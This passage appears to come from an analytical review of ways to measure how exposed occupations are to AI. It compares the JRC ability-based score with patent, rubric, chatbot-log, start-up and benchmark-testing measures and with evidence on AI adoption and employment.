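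Every step of this argument could fail. Demand might not grow enough, and the evidence on persuasion weakens the assumption that machines lack social skills. A consultant who analyses a client's problem and then persuades the client to accept a solution may face competition from machines in both parts of the job.

The score also leaves out the factors that determine whether employers adopt AI, such as its cost and the need to reorganise work. Tolan and colleagues cite work by the economists Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé in which adopting AI can slow its further adoption. If AI replaces workers easily, labour's share of income falls, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to invest in more AI.

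OpenAI tries to include several of these factors in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, which combines exposure with three questions: whether a job still needs a human for reasons such as trust or regulation, whether AI will reorganise the work instead of replacing the worker, and whether lower prices will increase demand. These questions are closer to what a worker wants to know, but answering them takes more judgement than counting research documents.

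Fernandez Macias, who helped create the JRC method, later argued in *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026) that whether a machine can take over a job depends on how employers organise the work, not on what the tasks contain. He divides labour into carrying out specified operations and exercising judgement, and holds that machines can replace only the first. His historical example is Taylorism, the early twentieth-century system of breaking factory work into prescribed steps. Managers first took the judgement out of the work, and machines usually came afterwards.

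If he is right, two firms could employ people in the same occupation, with the same exposure score, and only one firm could automate the job. His further claim that AI cannot fully replace human labour is less convincing. It depends on the view that AI only simulates agency, since a real agent could refuse and resist as workers can. An employer who wants a report may not care whether the judgement behind it is real, as long as the report is good.

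Early evidence from job advertisements is more consistent with AI assisting workers than replacing them. The Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER, 2026) reported in a June policy brief that advertisements in occupations exposed to AI had increased. Employers were also asking for more judgement, decision-making and leadership alongside skills in AI and data. But advertisements only show whom firms want to hire, and a firm can advertise for new specialists while cutting other staff.

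## How the score compares with other measures

Measures of how exposed jobs are to AI differ mainly in what they count as evidence of exposure. The JRC researchers count how often documents mention benchmarks, because results on different benchmarks have no common scale. Others have used experts' opinions, patents, workers' ratings of tasks, chatbot conversations, start-ups' products and tests of AI systems. Two careful measures can therefore give the same occupation very different scores without either being wrong.

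### Frey and Osborne's probability of automation

The best-known figure in this field, the 2013 estimate by Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, is based on probabilities of automation rather than an exposure score. According to *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not, given the technology the experts could foresee. They then trained a program on those labels and on O*NET descriptions to estimate the probability of automation for the remaining occupations. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

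An exposure percentile ranks an occupation against others. Unlike a probability of automation, it is not a forecast and cannot be added up across the workforce to estimate how many jobs will be automated. General office clerks have a percentile of 0.798, which means that about four fifths of the other occupation groups rank lower, not that clerks have an 80% chance of losing their jobs. Because the score is a ranking, about half of all occupations will always be above 0.5, however much or little AI can do.

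Frey and Osborne's figure would be more useful to a policymaker if it were reliable, but the experts judged whole occupations, even though tasks vary a good deal within them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that nobody knows how accurately the program classified the remaining occupations. Results also depend on which technology is measured. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, points out in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that earlier measures of computerisation found the most risk in lower-paid, repetitive jobs, while recent measures of AI point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

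### Rubrics, patents and benchmark trends

Tolan and colleagues compared their ranking with three other AI exposure scores:

- Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) used a rubric, a list of properties that make a task suitable for machine learning. One property is that large digital datasets of inputs and outputs exist or that someone could create them. People recruited online applied the rubric to tasks.
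- Michael Webb (2020) compared patents with job descriptions. He found AI patents by keyword, extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions.
- Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) fitted straight-line trends to results on AI benchmarks collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They then linked this progress to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation.

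The JRC team converted the three scores from US occupation codes to ISCO-3 and compared percentiles. Spearman's ρ with the JRC score was 0.307 for the rubric, 0.372 for the patents and 0.455 for the benchmark trends. All three correlations are low, though very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the highest, one ranking explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The JRC score was close to all three other scores for cleaners, waiters, care workers and electrotechnology engineers.

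Drivers rank much higher in the Felten score than in the JRC score. Tolan and colleagues suggest this may be because the Foundation's benchmarks concentrate on perception, which driving depends on, or because the JRC task list does not explicitly cover navigation. The first reason is more convincing. The JRC team found little AI research on navigation, so adding navigation tasks would make drivers' score depend more on a neglected ability and probably lower it, unless the new tasks also involved visual processing.

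The researchers also object that the rubric may miss tasks nobody has yet tried to adapt for AI, because it depends on a suitable dataset, which often exists only because someone has already considered using AI for the task. Their method avoids this problem by linking tasks to AI through abilities.

These correlations don't show that any of the scores predicts what happens to jobs. All four measures combine a description of work with a description of AI, and none uses data on employment or AI adoption. The JRC score also draws partly on O*NET, the main source for the other three. Any two measures that rate desk work as more exposed than manual work will agree to some extent.

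Later scores agree much more closely. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 across broad US occupation groups between a newer version of the Felten index and a widely used score for language models. For detailed occupations, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.853 between the Felten index and a score for exposure to language models. If one of two scores this similar is misleading, the other probably is too.

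### Ratings of tasks

The widely used score for language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge each task in O*NET, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Unlike the JRC score, theirs can be used to say how much of a job is exposed. About 19% of US workers were in jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed.

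Measured exposure depends heavily on who does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that gave the same rubric to three newer models from different companies. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. These occupations are similar to the managers and machine operators that moved most in the JRC ranking when the team changed the annotators' votes. The two methods are very different but gave their least consistent results for similar jobs, which suggests that a list of tasks describes this work badly.

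For the ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues also surveyed workers. They took a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's national classification of occupations, and asked 1,640 people employed in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own occupational groups. Polish and international experts then reviewed a large sample of the ratings over several rounds. The researchers used the corrected ratings to build an AI model that scored the tasks in the international classification.

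Another measure ranks clerical occupations highest. The JRC ranking also places many clerks high, but below engineers and software developers, and clerical scores vary widely. Numerical clerks score 0.857, while client information workers score 0.412 and tellers 0.387. Current AI may do a clerk's tasks easily even if those tasks require fewer of the abilities that researchers study intensively.

Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the most exposed category (4.7% of women and 2.4% of men). They expect most of these jobs to change rather than disappear, because most occupations include tasks that still need a person. Their ratings are useful for identifying which tasks generative AI could do now, but they leave out other kinds of AI, which the JRC benchmarks include.

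### Records of chatbot use

Microsoft researchers used records of what people do with AI instead of opinions about it. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for the user's goal and once for the chatbot's action. In 40% of conversations, the goal and the action had no activity in common. For example, a user may want to repair a machine, while the chatbot only explains how.

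For each side, the occupation's score is

*score* = Σⱼ *uⱼ* × *cⱼ* × *sⱼ* × *wⱼ*

Here *uⱼ* is 1 if activity *j* makes up at least 0.05% of chatbot use and 0 otherwise, *cⱼ* is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task, *sⱼ* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *wⱼ* is the activity's importance to the occupation. The researchers average the two sides into one score. The 0.05% threshold stops the most popular uses from dominating, but it strongly affects the size of the scores, so they are better for comparing occupations than for judging how much of a job AI can do.

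Computing, sales and administrative support rank high on Tomlinson and colleagues' measure. The JRC measure gives shop salespersons a low score of 0.092, but the categories don't match exactly, because US sales occupations also include jobs with more office work. Tolan and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed on the JRC measure, while Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation with wages (r = 0.13).

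These records show where people already use a chatbot with some success, but not what AI could do for people who haven't tried it. Records from a free consumer chatbot may also poorly reflect the work that firms do with specialised or confidential systems.

### Products that start-ups build

Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024), in *Follow the money*, based their measure on the AI start-ups that investors fund. They took descriptions of almost 1,000 AI start-ups funded by Y Combinator, a US start-up investor, and of more than 1,000 occupations in O*NET. For every pair, they used the language model Llama 3 to assess whether the start-up's product could replace at least one essential task of the occupation. An occupation's score depends on how many start-ups have such a product.

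In Fenoaltea and colleagues' ranking, general office clerks come first and data scientists also rank high. Judges and paediatric surgeons rank near the bottom, although their work involves much of the reasoning and reading that ability-based scores treat as exposed. The JRC scores legal professionals at 0.731 and medical doctors at 0.714. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the low scores for judges and surgeons to the serious consequences of mistakes and to ethical and legal barriers, which discourage start-ups from trying to replace them.

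The JRC itself used this index in its brief *Challenges and opportunities for the EU labour market from AI development* (European Commission, 2025), which contrasts "potential" exposure, based on what AI could do, with "actual" exposure, based on start-ups. In the brief, Germany and Belgium have the most actual exposure in the EU, while Sweden and Italy have the largest gaps between the two measures. Potential exposure is higher than actual exposure in Sweden and lower in Italy.

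"Actual" is too strong a word for this, because a funded start-up may never find a customer, and one American investor's choices are a questionable guide to workplaces in Italy. Like the JRC score, the index measures effort, but of a commercial kind. It is most useful for seeing which occupations new companies hope to change.

### Tested abilities

The main weakness of the JRC score is that it relies on counting research about AI instead of testing AI systems. The August 2026 report by Prunty and colleagues comes closest to fixing this. They test the systems and, like the JRC, describe work and AI by the same abilities.

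The researchers assembled 19,535 test items from 22 benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each capability every item demands. The researchers then gave the items to six AI systems from Google and OpenAI and estimated each system's capabilities from its right and wrong answers. In their statistical model, success depends on the margin between each of a system's capabilities and the item's demand for it, and the smallest margins count most. A system that knows the relevant facts but cannot plan will therefore tend to fail an item that requires both knowledge and planning.

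To find out what work requires, the team used answers from 410 employees in six broad fields, such as logistics and customer service. Each chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities they thought most essential. A system's suitability *S* for an activity is then

log *S* = Σₖ *wₖ* × *cₖ*

where *wₖ* is the weight of capability *k* and *cₖ* is the logarithm of the system's tested level. This has almost the same form as the JRC score, with tested capability in place of research intensity.

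All six systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of things out of sight. The result for social cognition fits the evidence that AI systems are good at persuasion. Research intensity did not reflect either strength. But the tests were mostly text, and a system may pass a written test about other people's beliefs by recognising a familiar pattern.

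The profiles distinguish between AI systems better than between jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities because nearly all of them draw on the same core abilities of planning, memory and language. The study also covers only six fields, compared with the Joint Research Centre's 119 occupations, and the team has not yet checked its suitability scores against results at work. The profiles can help a firm decide which system to try for which activity, but they cannot replace a ranking of occupations.

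Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their 18 capabilities, "attention and inhibitory control" and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), because the two language models' ratings of which items required them did not match. The rank correlations between the two models' ratings were at most 0.09 for these capabilities, compared with at least 0.38 for the 16 they kept.

This matters for the JRC score because attention and search has a high weight in every occupation and was among the most researched abilities. The evidence is indirect, since the JRC annotators were people judging work tasks and used a different definition of attention. But almost any task needs some attention, so it is hard to decide when a task needs enough to count. The JRC team's 88% consensus is an average across all the abilities, so agreement on any one of them could be poor. Reporting agreement for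 each ability would show whether attention should have so much influence on the score.

### Which measure suits which question

| Measure | Evidence of AI's reach | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| JRC score | Mentions of benchmarks | Which occupations draw on the abilities that AI researchers work on most? |
| Frey and Osborne | Experts' labels for occupations | Which occupations did experts expect machines to be able to take over? |
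| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | A rubric for tasks | Which tasks have the properties that suit machine learning? |
| Webb | Patents | Which tasks resemble what AI inventors have patented? |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Progress on benchmarks | Which occupations use abilities in which AI has improved? |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Workers' and experts' ratings | Which tasks could generative AI automate now? |
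| Tomlinson and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | For which work do people already use AI successfully? |
| Fenoaltea and colleagues | Start-ups' products | Which occupations are new companies trying to change? |
| Prunty and colleagues | Tests of AI systems | Which AI system best suits a given activity? |

### What an average hides

Most exposure scores average over tasks. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection that two occupations with the same average can fare differently if one has a bottleneck, a task that AI cannot do and that holds up all the others. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks they still do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages can rise if AI takes over the parts of a job that need less expertise, and fall if it lets more people do the expert parts.

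The JRC score averages over abilities, but it has the same problem. For the surgeon in the earlier example, the ordinary average of the two research intensities, 0.20 and 0.05, is 0.125. A geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use for suitability, gives 0.10, and using only the lower intensity gives 0.05. But the JRC team could not simply switch to a geometric mean, because metacognition had no benchmarks and so had an intensity of zero. Every occupation that needs metacognition would then score zero.

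### Task data from the United States

Most measures describe jobs with O*NET, a US database, so researchers elsewhere have to assume that workers in their countries do the same work as Americans with the same job title. Tolan and colleagues say this reliance on US data is a main difference between other scores and theirs. They combined O*NET with two surveys in which European workers describe what they do.

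The JRC measure gives each occupation a single set of ratings for all countries. Lewandowski and colleagues adapted the Felten index to surveys of workers and found that differences in tasks account for about 78% of the variation in exposure between countries, and the mix of occupations for 22%. This makes the JRC ranking a doubtful guide outside Europe. The finding doesn't contradict earlier European work that found little variation, because Lewandowski's data include poor countries.

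Separate ratings for each European country would need more data. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey included interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, an average of fewer than ten people per country in each of the 119 occupation groups.

### Exposure, use and employment

Some exposure scores predict who uses AI. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) used the 2024 survey and an Eloundou-type score. About 12% of European workers used generative AI in their jobs, and occupational exposure strongly predicted use. The link was stronger for workers with higher education, more abstract work and more say in workplace decisions. Henseke detected no effect of adoption on workers' tasks.

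*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation (ρ) of 0.701 between the Eloundou scores and use of Anthropic's Claude models across 756 US occupations. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), workers' reported use of AI in 2024 increased with exposure, regardless of which of nine AI raters produced the score. Exposure rankings may therefore be more reliable than exposure amounts, which varied widely between models in the study by Yin and colleagues.

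An exposure score can predict AI use without adding much to what people already know. Murugan and colleagues combined the ILO ratings with employment data for 141 countries and found that more exposed countries used more AI. But the share of white-collar workers alone explained 91% of the differences in national exposure, so that share might have predicted AI use nearly as well.

The evidence on employment is weaker. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found falling employment and rising unemployment in highly exposed US occupations, according to Lund and colleagues. Some of the decline may have other causes, given the finding in the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research in which US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, and Danish research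 that found effects smaller than 1%.

Frank and colleagues found that no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of several explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Lund and colleagues, who describe this work, do not name the JRC score as part of the combination.

A brief search found no studies that test the JRC score itself against AI adoption or employment. Tolan and colleagues assumed that exposure and adoption go together so that they could discuss wages and inequality, but they did not test this assumption. The 2024 European survey could provide a first test because it covers both workers' occupations and their use of generative AI. To improve forecasts of that use, the JRC score would need to predict it better than a simple measure, such as whether people work at a computer. If it did not, the 14 abilities might still help explain why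 an occupation is exposed.
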